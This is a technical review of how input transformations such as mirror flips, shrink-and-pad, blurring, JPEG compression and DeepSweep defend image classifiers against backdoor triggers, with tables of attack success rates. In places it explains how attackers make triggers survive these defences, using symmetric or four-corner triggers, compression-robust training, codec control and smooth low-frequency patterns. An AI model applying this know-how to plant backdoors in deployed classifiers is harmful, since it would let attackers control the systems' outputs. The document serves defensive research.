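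The attack comes from Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. To stop the victim's crops and flips from hiding the trigger during training, they copied the pattern to all four corners and mirrored each copy to match. A flip swaps the left and right copies, and because they are mirror images of each other, the result looks exactly as it did before. If S stamps the trigger on an image, then

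Flip(S(x)) = S(Flip(x))

Flipping an image of a truck with the trigger gives the same picture as stamping the trigger on a truck that faces the other way. The trigger is still intact and in its usual places, so the network outputs the target label.

The four copies also give the trigger more chances to return to its original position under ShrinkPad. When the shrunken image is placed in any corner of the canvas, the patch in that corner is back where it started. This happens in four of nine placements with ShrinkPad-2 and four of 25 with ShrinkPad-4, compared with one of 25 for a single patch under ShrinkPad-4. If Li and colleagues used the four-corner version, this could explain why the label-consistent attack had the highest ASR of the three attacks at every setting from ShrinkPad-2 to ShrinkPad-4 on both networks. On VGG-19 under ShrinkPad-2, for example, its ASR was 67.1%, against 22.7%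 for BadNets.

One patch in its corner is not always enough to trigger the attack, however. With ShrinkPad-1, every placement returns one of the four patches to its corner and moves the others by one pixel, and ASR on ResNet-34 fell from 98.7% to 64.0%. With ShrinkPad-4 it fell to 4.8%, well below the 16% of placements that return a patch to its corner. Shrinking the patches, or having three of the four out of place, seems to stop most attacks.

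A trigger can defeat Flip without occupying all four corners if it is mirror-symmetric and centered on the image's vertical midline. The reading glasses that Chen and colleagues used against face recognition are nearly symmetric on a face looking straight into the camera, so flipping the photograph would probably leave that backdoor working. Attackers who train a network to withstand both flipping and shrink-and-pad are a more serious problem, but a symmetric trigger requires no special training.

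### Images that a mirror changes

Flipping suits CIFAR-10 unusually well because mirroring an image, such as one of a frog, doesn't change its class. It is a poor choice when left and right carry meaning, as in GTSRB, which contains pairs of signs that are close to mirror images, such as "turn left ahead" and "turn right ahead", or "keep left" and "keep right". A flipped "turn left" sign is a valid picture of a "turn right" sign, and a good classifier will label it that way, so the defence would itself cause a misclassification.

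For such pairs the user could swap the answer back, reading "right" as "left" whenever the image has been flipped. This fails for classes whose mirror image is not another class. A flipped speed limit sign has reversed numerals, which the network never saw in training, and most handwritten digits and nearly all text have the same problem. Li and colleagues did not test Flip on such images, so the loss of under one point on CIFAR-10 doesn't show how well Flip would work on them.

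ShrinkPad preserves left-right orientation, so it is the safer default for signs and text. However, it shrinks the characters, which matters if they were already barely legible.

### A trigger made from an adversarial perturbation

Li and colleagues also tested a universal adversarial perturbation, a trigger that is harder for other defences to handle. It is a single faint pattern computed to make a network misclassify almost any image it is added to. They computed one on a clean network and used it as the trigger in a BadNets-style attack, so the poisoned network learned to link the pattern with the target label. Unlike the 3×3 square, this trigger looks like noise.

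| Defence | VGG-19, clean / ASR | ResNet-34, clean / ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9 / 100 | 93.9 / 100 |
| Flip | 88.9 / 3.6 | 93.6 / 0.7 |
| ShrinkPad-4 | 85.0 / 12.4 | 91.5 / 6.2 |
| Fine-Pruning | 46.9 / 0 | 87.8 / 1.6 |
| Neural Cleanse | 48.0 / 100 | 73.3 / 100 |
| Autoencoder | 84.0 / 11.6 | 85.9 / 4.5 |

Neural Cleanse had no effect on the attack and badly damaged clean accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that it failed to find the trigger because a noisy pattern is much harder to reconstruct than a compact square. Fine-Pruning assumes that the backdoor is in neurons that ordinary images hardly use. Li and colleagues argue that this needn't hold for a trigger computed from the effects of all the neurons, and on VGG-19, removing the backdoor reduced clean accuracy by nearly half. They consider Fine-Pruning a failure overall, which seems harsh for ResNet-34, where it left clean accuracy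 at 87.8% and ASR at 1.6%.

Flip was the best defence here on both networks. ShrinkPad-4 did worse than it had against the patches. On both networks, its ASR was slightly higher than the autoencoder's, though its clean accuracy was also higher. The paper doesn't explain why Flip did better than ShrinkPad. Perhaps shrinking and moving a fine pattern by a few pixels leaves parts of it roughly aligned with what the network learned, while mirroring misaligns it everywhere except near the midline.

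The ranking of defences therefore depends heavily on the trigger. Flipping is useless against the four-corner patch and nearly perfect against this pattern, and a user who doesn't know the trigger can't tell in advance which case applies.

### Changing colours instead of positions

Flip and ShrinkPad both move the trigger, while the noise and colour changes that failed against BadNets leave it in place. Li and colleagues tested those changes on ResNet-34 against all three attacks.

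The noise was Gaussian, meaning each pixel value shifted up or down by a random, usually small amount. Its standard deviation, the typical size of the shift, ranged from 5 to 20 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale.

| Noise (standard deviation) | BadNets, clean / ASR | Blended, clean / ASR | Label-consistent, clean / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.2 / 100 | 90.8 / 100 | 90.9 / 98.7 |
| 10 | 79.8 / 100 | 81.4 / 100 | 81.9 / 99.1 |
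| 15 | 58.1 / 100 | 64.5 / 99.9 | 65.1 / 99.4 |
| 20 | 36.4 / 100 | 46.0 / 99.5 | 44.6 / 99.6 |

The Blended square was almost as robust as the BadNets one. The label-consistent attack became slightly more effective as the noise grew, perhaps because the network had less of the object to use.

The square's contrast explains much of this. Black and white pixels differ by 255, so noise of about 20 leaves them easy to tell apart. Even the Blended square, at 20% strength, changes the gap between a pixel under white and a pixel under black by 51, and a filter that sums over nine pixels averages out some of the noise. The features that distinguish a cat from a dog at 32×32 are much fainter, so the noise obscures them first.

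The colour tests changed hue, contrast, brightness or saturation by a random amount, up to a limit of 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. The changes affected the label-consistent attack most, lowering its ASR from 98.7% to 92.6% when brightness varied by up to 40%. Clean accuracy stayed within about two points of its original value, except under hue changes, which lowered it by up to seven points.

Flipping, which moves pixels without changing their colour values, lowers the BadNets ASR to the level of ordinary misclassification, while the colour changes, which leave every pixel in place, barely reduce it. Li and colleagues recommend spatial transformations for this reason, and add that shrinking also changes the trigger's appearance.

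However, their evidence covers only mild changes in appearance. Darkening only the square's grey pixels, as in the earlier experiment, reduced ASR sharply. Noise and colour shifts preserve most of the contrast between neighbouring pixels. Averaging neighbouring pixels reduces that contrast directly, and could disable a small, sharp trigger without moving it.

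## What do blurring and JPEG compression remove from a triggered image?

Blurring and JPEG compression leave a trigger where it is and remove fine detail from the whole image. How much of a trigger they destroy depends largely on how quickly its brightness changes from one pixel to the next.

### Spatial frequency

Any row of pixel values is a sum of waves, each alternating smoothly between lighter and darker. The spatial frequency f of a wave is the number of light-dark cycles it completes per pixel, so a wave that repeats every 8 pixels has f = 1/8. The fastest wave a pixel grid can hold alternates between light and dark at every pixel, so it repeats every two pixels and has f = 1/2. In a two-dimensional image, each wave has a horizontal and a vertical frequency. A checkerboard with one-pixel squares has a frequency of 1/2 in both directions.

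Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies, because brightness usually changes gradually and sharp edges take up little of the picture. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) averaged the frequency content of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 photographs of faces. The average fell steadily towards higher frequencies, consistent with older studies that found strength falls roughly as 1/f². By that rule, a wave that repeats every 8 pixels is 16 times as strong as one that alternates from pixel to pixel.

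They then added eight kinds of trigger to the images, including the BadNets square, the Hello Kitty blend and several nearly invisible patterns. Every trigger raised the high frequencies well above their normal level, for different reasons:

- A small patch has abrupt edges, and it takes many fast waves to build something that occupies only a few pixels.
- A blend adds two unrelated pictures together, so neighbouring pixels differ more than they would in either picture alone.
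- Invisible perturbations often consist of high frequencies to begin with.
- Triggers made by a generative network carry traces of the steps that the network uses to enlarge its internal maps.

These traces are strong enough to detect. Zeng and colleagues trained a detector on the frequency content of clean images and of images randomly damaged with blocks, noise, shadows or faint overlays. It never saw real triggers during training, yet it caught 98.5% of triggered images on average. On CIFAR-10 it caught 90.5% of BadNets images, while a detector trained on raw pixels caught 1.4%. False alarms were a bigger problem. The reported accuracies imply that the detector flagged about 2% of clean images on CIFAR-10 and 12% on GTSRB. When trained on CIFAR-10 and used on GTSRB without adjustment, it flagged over 60% of clean images.

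A low-pass operation, which keeps low frequencies and removes high ones, won't necessarily disable all eight triggers. The detector needs only some unusual high-frequency content in the image, but blurring works only if the network depends on that content. A trigger can have sharp edges while most of its signal is in low frequencies.

### Gaussian blur

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The weights follow a bell curve whose standard deviation σ, measured in pixels, sets the strength of the blur. Blurring leaves each wave in place and multiplies its height by

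exp(−2π²σ²f²)

A Gaussian blur with σ = 1 leaves 0.7% of the amplitude of a pattern that alternates every pixel (f = 1/2). It leaves 29% for a wave 4 pixels long, 73% for 8 pixels, and 93% for 16 pixels. A checkerboard alternates in both directions, so the reduction applies twice and leaves about 0.005%.

The same calculation gives very different results for two patches of equal size. Suppose an image has a 3×3 square in a plain grey area and is blurred with σ = 1. If the square is solid white, its centre pixel keeps 78% of its contrast with the grey. If the nine pixels alternate between black and white, none of them keeps more than 5%. A frequency detector might flag both squares because both have sharp edges, but blurring removes only the alternating one. Random noise, in which each pixel varies independently, keeps about 28% of its typical contrast.

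These proportions don't depend on the trigger's strength. If the attacker doubles the trigger's contrast, twice as much remains after the blur.

### JPEG compression

JPEG also reduces fast waves more than slow ones, and Das and colleagues described its effect as "selective blurring". It works as follows:

1. Convert each pixel from red, green and blue to one brightness value and two colour values.
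2. Reduce the resolution of the colour channels, usually by averaging each 2×2 group of pixels. This step, chroma subsampling, exploits the fact that people see fine detail in brightness much better than in colour.
3. Cut each channel into blocks of 8×8 pixels, subtract 128 from every value, and apply the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites the block as a sum of 64 wave patterns.
4. Divide each of the 64 results by an entry in a table and round to the nearest whole number. This is called quantisation.
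5. Pack the whole numbers into a file. To show the picture, a program multiplies them by the same table entries and reverses the other steps.

For a block with values g(x, y), where x and y run from 0 to 7, the DCT coefficient for frequencies u and v is

F(u, v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σₓ Σᵧ g(x, y) cos((2x + 1)uπ/16) cos((2y + 1)vπ/16)

where C(0) = 1/√2 and C is 1 otherwise. F(0, 0) measures the block's average brightness, and F(7, 7) measures the fastest alternation in both directions.

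Most of the loss happens in the rounding. The JPEG standard includes an example table for brightness, which common software uses unchanged at quality 50. Its entries range from 10 to 121, with the small ones at low frequencies. The software multiplies the entries by 0.5 at quality 75, 0.3 at 85 and 0.1 at 95, which reduces the entry for F(7, 7) from 99 to 50, 30 and 10 respectively.

Chroma subsampling happens before the rounding, and a program may apply it even at the highest quality. Das and colleagues compressed CIFAR-10 images perturbed by an adversarial attack called DeepFool, and the attack's success fell most steeply at quality 100, where the rounding does very little. They suggested that DeepFool mostly alters colour. Chroma subsampling should likewise weaken a backdoor trigger made of fine colour changes at constant brightness.

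### Working through two triggers

JPEG compression at quality 50 completely removes a checkerboard that raises and lowers alternate pixels of a plain grey 8×8 block by one grey level. The pattern's largest DCT coefficient, F(7, 7), is 6.57 and accounts for about two-thirds of its energy. Dividing 6.57 by the quantization step of 99 gives 0.07, which rounds to zero. The other coefficients are all below 2.4 and also round to zero.

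The solid white 3×3 square in the corner of a mid-grey block differs from the grey by 127 levels. Its largest coefficient, F(1, 1), is 178. The table entry there is 12, so JPEG stores 15 and decodes it as 180. Some of the square's high-frequency coefficients round to zero, which smears its edges, but the remaining coefficients hold about 95% of its energy (the sum of the squared coefficients), so the square is still obvious after compression.

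Unlike blurring, JPEG's rounding acts as a threshold, so it can remove a faint pattern entirely while a stronger copy of the same pattern survives. For example, blurring almost erases the alternating black-and-white square, but the square's contrast is so high that JPEG at quality 50 still keeps its largest coefficient, rounding it from 158 to 120.

In a photograph, the trigger's coefficients add to those of the picture, so a faint trigger may change a rounded value in one block but not in the next. JPEG's effect on a faint trigger therefore varies from picture to picture.

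### A checkerboard backdoor

In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a one-pixel checkerboard as a trigger, at a strength of ±10 grey levels on CIFAR-10. Assuming that neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, they found that this is the faint pattern that stands out most from the normal variation of photographs. They added it to 20 of the 50,000 training images, all from the target class, and left the labels correct. A ResNet-18 trained on this set had a clean accuracy of 94.55% and an attack success rate of 95.72%.

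Many elaborate defences failed against the checkerboard trigger. FT-SAM, which fine-tunes the network on clean images, left the attack success rate (ASR) at 94.81%, and a pruning method left it at 95.51%. JPEG compression did far better. The table gives ASR in percent on CIFAR-10 for the original checkerboard and for a coarser one with 2×2-pixel squares, at the strength used in training and at twice that strength.

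| JPEG quality | Fine, ±10 | Fine, ±20 | Coarse, ±10 | Coarse, ±20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 3.10 | 52.67 |
| 75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 23.87 | 94.64 |
| 85 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 47.54 | 98.44 |
| 95 | 44.77 | 89.17 | 52.81 | 98.01 |

At JPEG qualities from 50 to 85, the fine checkerboard failed even at double strength. The coarse one mostly survived, but Yang and colleagues used 100 poisoned images for it instead of 20, so the two results are not directly comparable. The same pattern held on 224×224 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. The fine trigger's attack success rate stayed at or below 0.21% at these qualities, while the coarse trigger's reached 67.86% at quality 50 when the attacker made it 50% stronger.

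Rounding to zero, as in the ±1 example, can't explain why the fine trigger failed, because the real trigger was ten times as strong. Its F(7, 7) is about 66, and 66 divided by 99 rounds up to 1, which the viewer turns back into 99. On a plain block, the alternation therefore survives quality 50, but it is distorted, swinging by about 24 levels in the middle of each block and by only 1 at the corners. At quality 85, F(7, 7) comes back as 60, close to its original value, yet ASR was 0.64%. Perhaps a backdoor learned from 20 images responds only to an even pattern, and JPEG makes the pattern uneven.

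Blurring is a better test of how much of the pattern the network needs because it weakens a checkerboard evenly. The "left" columns give the share of the pattern's height that each filter should leave, calculated from the filter's weights. The ASR columns show Yang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 at ±10. A mean filter takes a plain average over the square.

| Filter | Fine, left | Fine, ASR | Coarse, left | Coarse, ASR |
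|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian 3×3, σ = 0.5 | 33% | 95.97 | 62% | 43.50 |
| Gaussian 3×3, σ = 1 | 1% | 0.67 | 20% | 70.84 |
| Gaussian 3×3, σ = 2 | 8% | 0.85 | 13% | 51.31 |
| Mean 3×3 | 11% | 65.07 | 11% | 23.92 |
| Mean 5×5 | 4% | 1.18 | 4% | 15.30 |

A mild blur doesn't stop the attack, which fully succeeded with a third of the fine checkerboard left, about three grey levels. The filter with σ = 1 leaves a tenth of a grey level and does stop it. The filter with σ = 2 leaves more of the checkerboard than σ = 1 does, because these filters average only nine pixels and cut off the bell curve too early for the ideal Gaussian formula to apply.

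Two rows are hard to reconcile. A 3×3 Gaussian with σ = 2 has nearly the same weights as a 3×3 mean filter, but ASR was 0.85% with the Gaussian and 65.07% with the mean filter. The small difference in how much of the trigger they leave can't explain the gap, because doubling the trigger's strength under the Gaussian raised ASR only to 1.04%. The two experiments may have differed in some other way.

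The clean accuracy is also surprisingly high, at 88.41% with the 5×5 mean filter. A network trained only on sharp 32×32 images usually does much worse on images blurred that much. Yang and colleagues may have filtered the training images too, in which case the ASR is low partly because the backdoor never formed. A user who receives a finished network and blurs only its inputs would probably get lower clean accuracy, and might not get the same ASR.

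Two further tests tried narrower defences. One applied the DCT to the whole image and set the highest-frequency corner of the coefficients to zero. Removing 16 of the 1,024 coefficients in each colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image reduced the fine trigger's ASR to 1.18% and left clean accuracy at 94.72%, as high as without a defence. The coarse trigger's ASR remained at 51.54%. The other test estimated how much of the fine checkerboard each image contained and subtracted it. ASR was still 50.04%, even though this defence used the exact pattern, which no real user would know.

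### Noise, a logo and a computed patch

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, tested more ordinary triggers: Gaussian noise, the word "TEST" as a logo, and a TrojanNN trigger, which is a pattern that an attacker computes to excite particular neurons in the network. They poisoned 8% of the training data for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 4% for a VGG-16 that recognised 100 people in 224×224 photographs from the VGGFace collection. They then compressed the triggered test images with JPEG and WebP at quality 50, and with JPEG2000, which uses a different kind of wave pattern (wavelets), at a comparable setting. The table shows ASR in percent.

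| Data and trigger | No compression | JPEG | JPEG2000 | WebP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noise | 100 | 6.63 | 6.20 | 3.97 |
| CIFAR-10, logo | 99.84 | 85.58 | 86.29 | 86.79 |
| CIFAR-10, TrojanNN | 100 | 54.73 | 79.78 | 75.38 |
| VGGFace, noise | 100 | 11.45 | 14.60 | 12.85 |
| VGGFace, logo | 99.75 | 96.05 | 95.25 | 95.05 |
| VGGFace, TrojanNN | 99.75 | 96.55 | 96.40 | 96.30 |

After compression, ASR fell below 10% only for the noise trigger on CIFAR-10, although the abstract reports this for common attacks. The logo survived compression in every test, as the corner-square calculation would suggest for a pattern with solid strokes.

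The TrojanNN trigger lost almost half its effect under JPEG on CIFAR-10 and almost none on VGGFace. Image size is a likely reason. JPEG always works on blocks of 8×8 pixels, so if a trigger covers the same fraction of both images, its details are seven times as wide in a 224-pixel image as in a 32-pixel one. Fine detail on CIFAR-10 becomes a gradual change across pixels on VGGFace, which JPEG preserves. The two tests also used different networks and poisoning rates, so the comparison doesn't isolate size. Still, a quality setting that worked on small images may not work on large ones.

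The noise trigger, the weakest of the three, became robust to compression when Xue and colleagues trained the network on compressed and uncompressed copies of the triggered images and pushed it to process both in the same way. On CIFAR-10, the trigger then kept an ASR of 97.69% to 98.93% under all three formats, and clean accuracy was 83.41%, against 84.36% for a network without a backdoor. On VGGFace, ASR was 81.75% under JPEG and over 98% under the other two formats.

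Changing the compression format gave only partial protection. When the attacker trained with JPEG alone, ASR on CIFAR-10 was still 67.9% under JPEG2000 and 72.4% under WebP. The attack requires control of the training process. Someone who only adds images to a public dataset can include compressed copies but can't change how the victim trains.

### Compressing the training images too

Most image datasets are distributed as compressed files, so a trigger may have to survive compression before the network learns it. In *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, Li, Chen and Chen (2026) studied this case by compressing both clean and poisoned images before training. They tested three attacks with hard-to-see triggers, all of which work well on uncompressed data. The table gives ASR in percent for a ResNet-18 after ordinary JPEG compression. CelebA contains celebrity photographs, sorted here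 into eight classes. All images were 64×64.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTrojan | 10.82 | 30.02 | 30.23 |
| BppAttack | 43.92 | 43.23 | 30.86 |
| WaNet | 73.29 | 71.97 | 77.27 |

FTrojan, which changes selected frequency components, lost the most effectiveness. WaNet, which slightly bends the image, lost the least, which makes sense because a smooth warp moves whole edges and adds little fine texture. JPEG2000, BPG and three neural-network codecs gave nearly the same figures on CIFAR-10. The network mattered more than the codec. Under JPEG on CIFAR-10, WaNet's ASR was 73.29% with ResNet-18 but only 17.37% with MobileNetV2, a smaller network designed for phones.

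Compressing the training data removes the trigger but leaves the wrong labels, which these attacks give to between 5% and 20% of the images. Li, Chen and Chen trained a ResNet-18 on JPEG-compressed CIFAR-10 images with WaNet poisoning, and its clean accuracy was 80.58%, compared with 91.74% without poisoning. The wrong labels probably cause much of that gap.

Clean-label attacks don't have this side effect. SAA and Narcissus, two clean-label attacks that use faint computed perturbations, had attack success rates (ASRs) of 10.04% and 17.27% on GTSRB after compression with one of the neural codecs. Two attacks that use compression artifacts as the trigger also failed, with ASRs of 23.20% and 27.10% on CIFAR-10. These attacks rely on the difference between compressed poisoned images and uncompressed clean ones, which disappears when every image is compressed.

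Li, Chen and Chen then showed that an attacker who also controls the compression can restore most of the lost ASR. Some codecs can use more of the file for chosen parts of an image, which lets the attacker protect the trigger. With a neural codec on CIFAR-10, ASR rose from 12.53% to 94.91% for FTrojan, from 44.17% to 96.23% for BppAttack and from 77.58% to 98.43% for WaNet. They also introduced an attack whose trigger is uneven image quality, with some regions slightly sharper than others in a fixed layout. It reached an ASR of nearly 100% in almost every test.

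Li, Chen and Chen tested on GTSRB whether a further round of JPEG compression helps a defender. The networks had a clean accuracy of 97.4% to 99.1% before recompression. The table gives ASR in percent.

| Attack | No recompression | Quality 50 | Quality 75 | Quality 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTrojan, recovered | 89.34 | 10.83 | 17.87 | 25.56 |
| Uneven quality, 2×2 regions | 100 | 79.59 | 95.65 | 97.08 |
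| Uneven quality, 8×8 regions | 100 | 73.27 | 88.87 | 96.57 |

A second compression cancelled FTrojan's recovery, even at quality 90. It had little effect on the uneven-quality trigger, which varies over large regions. Recompression at quality 50 also lowered clean accuracy by 6.38 to 9.11 points, a large loss for a defence that left an ASR above 70%. At quality 75, the network attacked with the 8×8 layout still lost about six points.

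Coarse layouts also survived blurring better than fine ones. Li, Chen and Chen applied a Gaussian filter to all the training images before training. With a 7×7 filter, ASR was 96.21% for the 2×2 layout and 80.73% for the finer 8×8 one. They didn't report clean accuracy for this test, so it is unclear whether the classifier is still usable with such a strong filter.

A trigger optimised for one codec may not work under another. When Li, Chen and Chen optimised the Narcissus trigger for one neural codec, its ASR rose from 23.54% to 67.53% under that codec but was 11.07% under a different neural codec. This result covers only one trigger and one pair of codecs, and Xue and colleagues found much better transfer between formats when the attacker controls training. Keeping the system's codec secret still gives a defender some advantage.

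### Which triggers a low-pass operation can break

Blurring and JPEG compression are most likely to remove faint triggers that change from pixel to pixel, such as noise, the one-pixel checkerboard, FTrojan and the computed perturbations of some clean-label attacks. On small images, JPEG at quality 50 to 75 or a blur with σ of about 1 should weaken these triggers severely, though the evidence is stronger for JPEG. Milder settings are risky because the checkerboard backdoor kept nearly half its success at JPEG quality 95 and all of it after a blur with σ = 0.5.

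Whether a small, high-contrast patch survives blurring and JPEG compression depends on its internal pattern. A solid square or a logo with thick strokes will usually survive both. A 3×3 square of alternating black and white pixels should lose nearly all its contrast to a blur but may keep some of it under JPEG. This is a prediction from the arithmetic, since none of these studies blurred a BadNets image. Moving the patch is a better-tested way to disable the trigger.

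Low-pass operations should do little against triggers that vary slowly across the image, such as LF's smooth pattern, a wide stripe or a gentle warp. Their effect on stripes like SIG's depends on the wavelength, because a blur with σ = 1 removes most of a 4-pixel wave but little of a 16-pixel one. BppAttack partly survived compression, with ASR above 40% in two of the three JPEG tests on the ResNet-18, although its tiny colour steps had seemed fragile.

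Attackers can also choose a smooth trigger from the start. Zeng and colleagues built one with no visible high-frequency traces and poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with it. The attack success rate was 97.25%, and clean accuracy was 84.54%, against 85.50% for the unpoisoned network. Ordinary patches and pictures that they had passed through a low-pass filter beforehand averaged a 75.54% success rate. They didn't test blur or JPEG as a defence against these triggers, but a filter has little left to remove from a pattern that is already smooth.

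## Which transformation works best, and do combinations help?

Each transformation disables some triggers but not others, so some researchers have tested many transformations to find the one that works against the most triggers. Others have applied several in sequence, or compared a network's predictions on several altered copies of the same image.

### Screening 71 transformations

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) ran the largest screening in *DEEPSWEEP*. Their library contains 22 transformations that move or drop pixels, 16 that compress or smooth the image, 27 that add noise or change colours, and six designed as defences against adversarial examples.

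They tried each one on three backdoored networks. Two were ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-10, one with faint noise over the whole image as its trigger and one with a small pattern in the bottom right corner. The third was a VGG-16 trained on PubFig, a set of photographs of 83 celebrities, with a watermark across the picture as its trigger. They kept the six transformations that left clean accuracy above 70% on all three networks and ranked them by average ASR. The table gives clean accuracy and then ASR, in percent, for each.

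| Transformation | Noise, CIFAR-10 | Corner pattern, CIFAR-10 | Watermark, PubFig | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 / 98.5 | 89.5 / 98.0 | 96.0 / 100 | 98.8 |
| Random shift, rotation and scaling | 80.5 / 64.5 | 84.0 / 25.0 | 74.0 / 87.0 | 58.8 |
| Median filter on a lightened image | 79.0 / 68.0 | 81.5 / 28.5 | 94.0 / 82.0 | 59.5 |
| Median filter on a shrunken image | 84.5 / 67.0 | 87.0 / 50.5 | 94.5 / 83.9 | 67.1 |
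| Random shrinking and padding | 84.5 / 65.0 | 87.5 / 62.5 | 95.5 / 94.0 | 73.8 |
| Median filter on a shrunken, darkened image | 73.5 / 71.5 | 70.5 / 64.5 | 83.5 / 99.0 | 78.3 |
| Lens distortion | 71.5 / 97.0 | 89.0 / 99.0 | 95.5 / 89.0 | 95.0 |

The last column averages the other three. The paper gives averages of 58.3 for the random shift and 89.2 for the lens distortion, which don't match its own rows. Each figure is based on 200 images, so chance alone can move an ASR near 50% by about seven points either way.

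None of these transformations would protect a user on its own. The best one still left almost six in ten triggers working on average, and the watermark's ASR never fell below 82%.

Three of the six use a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of the pixels around it. A 5×5 median filter erases a white 3×3 square on grey, away from the edges, because the square fills at most nine of the 25 pixels in the window, so the middle value is grey. A moderate blur leaves most of the square's contrast. In a corner, the result depends on how the software fills the part of the window outside the image. If it repeats the edge pixels, six of the nine white pixels stay white.

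By the paper's own figures, a mirror flip should have been on the list. In a later comparison on the same three networks, Flip kept clean accuracy at 89% or more and had an average ASR of 77.5%, slightly better than the fifth function in the table and much better than the sixth. Qiu and colleagues don't explain why they left it out. Flip's results varied widely by trigger, however, with an ASR of 38.5% for the watermark and over 96% for each of the other two.

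### Fine-tuning the network as well

Qiu and colleagues concluded that transforming the input isn't enough, and built a defence that also changes the network. It works in two stages:

1. Apply all six transformations to 10,000 clean images and fine-tune the backdoored network on the results for five epochs (passes through the data).
2. When the network is in use, apply a lighter set of transformations to every incoming image before classifying it.

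They chose the lighter set by testing every combination of the six transformations on the fine-tuned networks and taking the one with the lowest ASR. It consists of the median filter on a lightened image, the median filter on a shrunken image, and the random shift, rotation and scaling.

They also ran the stages separately on the three search networks, again with clean accuracy first.

| Treatment | Noise, CIFAR-10 | Corner pattern, CIFAR-10 | Watermark, PubFig |
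|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 / 98.5 | 89.5 / 99.0 | 96.0 / 100 |
| Six transformations on inputs, no fine-tuning | 61.0 / 42.0 | 64.5 / 13.5 | 40.0 / 36.0 |
| Fine-tuning only | 78.5 / 39.0 | 80.0 / 11.0 | 90.0 / 0 |
| Fine-tuning, then six on inputs | 79.0 / 20.5 | 80.5 / 8.0 | 84.0 / 1.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then three on inputs | 81.0 / 18.0 | 82.5 / 8.0 | 91.0 / 1.0 |

Without fine-tuning, stacking the six transformations lowers ASR further than any one of them alone, but it also reduces clean accuracy by 25 to 56 points. A black-box user can't fine-tune, so these are the results they would get. The paper doesn't report results for a shorter chain of the three lighter transformations on an unmodified network, so it doesn't show whether that would give a better trade-off.

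Fine-tuning accounted for most of the reduction in ASR on these three networks, and transforming the inputs afterwards reduced it much further only for the noise trigger. But on a fourth network, trained on PubFig with a square trigger, fine-tuning alone left ASR at 100%, while the full defence brought it down to 1.5%. Each stage can therefore fail in cases where the other works. The experiments did not include fine-tuning on untransformed images as a control, so it is hard to tell how much the six transformations contributed to the effect of fine-tuning.

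The complete defence was then tested against eight attacks across three datasets and three network designs. The added attacks included a 5×5 white BadNets square on LeNet-8, a small network trained on GTSRB, and an "all-to-all" version of BadNets in which the trigger shifts each image's predicted class to the next one on the list. Clean accuracy comes first in each pair. A dash means Neural Cleanse didn't find the attacker's target label and so couldn't repair the network.

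| Attack | None | DeepSweep | Flip | ShrinkPad-4 | Fine-Pruning | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, CIFAR-10 (search) | 90.0 / 98.5 | 81.0 / 18.0 | 90.0 / 96.5 | 85.5 / 73.5 | 86.0 / 99.0 | – |
| Corner pattern, CIFAR-10 (search) | 89.5 / 99.0 | 82.5 / 8.0 | 89.0 / 97.5 | 85.0 / 98.5 | 86.0 / 88.0 | – |
| Watermark, PubFig (search) | 96.0 / 100 | 91.0 / 1.0 | 93.0 / 38.5 | 96.0 / 99.5 | 90.9 / 100 | 88.0 / 2.5 |
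| Watermark, CIFAR-10 | 83.0 / 100 | 78.5 / 4.5 | 83.0 / 88.0 | 72.0 / 100 | 83.5 / 19.5 | 89.5 / 8.5 |
| Square, CIFAR-10 | 88.0 / 100 | 78.0 / 4.0 | 77.5 / 9.0 | 80.0 / 7.5 | 84.5 / 23.5 | 91.0 / 15.5 |
| Square, PubFig | 95.5 / 100 | 87.0 / 1.5 | 91.5 / 1.5 | 94.0 / 1.5 | 85.5 / 100 | 81.0 / 1.0 |
| BadNets, GTSRB | 96.0 / 98.5 | 90.5 / 3.5 | 53.5 / 0.5 | 94.5 / 8.0 | 93.0 / 2.0 | 96.0 / 19.0 |
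| BadNets all-to-all, CIFAR-10 | 87.5 / 67.0 | 76.5 / 2.0 | 85.5 / 2.0 | 62.5 / 13.0 | 63.0 / 5.5 | – |
| Average | 90.7 / 95.4 | 83.1 / 5.3 | 82.8 / 41.7 | 83.7 / 50.2 | 84.1 / 54.7 | 89.1 / 38.9 |

DeepSweep has by far the lowest average ASR, but it lowers clean accuracy by about eight points. For the Neural Cleanse average, Qiu and colleagues supplied the true target labels that the method had failed to find. They also tested Fine-Pruning followed by one epoch of fine-tuning. The fine-tuning restored clean accuracy to 88.2% on average but raised average ASR to 64.2%. On GTSRB, ASR went from 2.0% back up to 54.5%, which supports Li and colleagues' decision to leave out fine-tuning.

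DeepSweep did better than the simple transformations against the noise and watermark triggers, and against the corner pattern that neither Flip nor ShrinkPad-4 could disable. Against compact squares, the simple transformations did about as well. Flip matched DeepSweep's ASR on the PubFig square and the all-to-all attack, and kept 4.5 and 9 points more clean accuracy, respectively. But Flip halved the GTSRB classifier's accuracy, as expected, because mirroring can turn one sign into another.

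The comparison favours DeepSweep, which needs the network's weights and 10,000 clean images, while Flip and ShrinkPad need neither. PubFig has only 11,070 training images, so a user with 10,000 clean images could consider training a new network. The paper also doesn't report poisoned accuracy.

### Does the chosen policy generalise?

Qiu and colleagues searched with three attacks and tested whether the result carried over to the other five. Average ASR was 3.1% on those five, compared with 9.0% on the original three. The GTSRB result is the best evidence that it carried over, because the search used neither that dataset nor LeNet-8.

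The held-back attacks were an easy test, though. Flip alone reduced the ASR of four of the five to 9% or less. The exception is the CIFAR-10 watermark, and the search had already included a watermark on another dataset. All eight triggers are static. The set has no warps, smooth low-frequency patterns or triggers that change from image to image, any of which would have been a much harder test of the policy.

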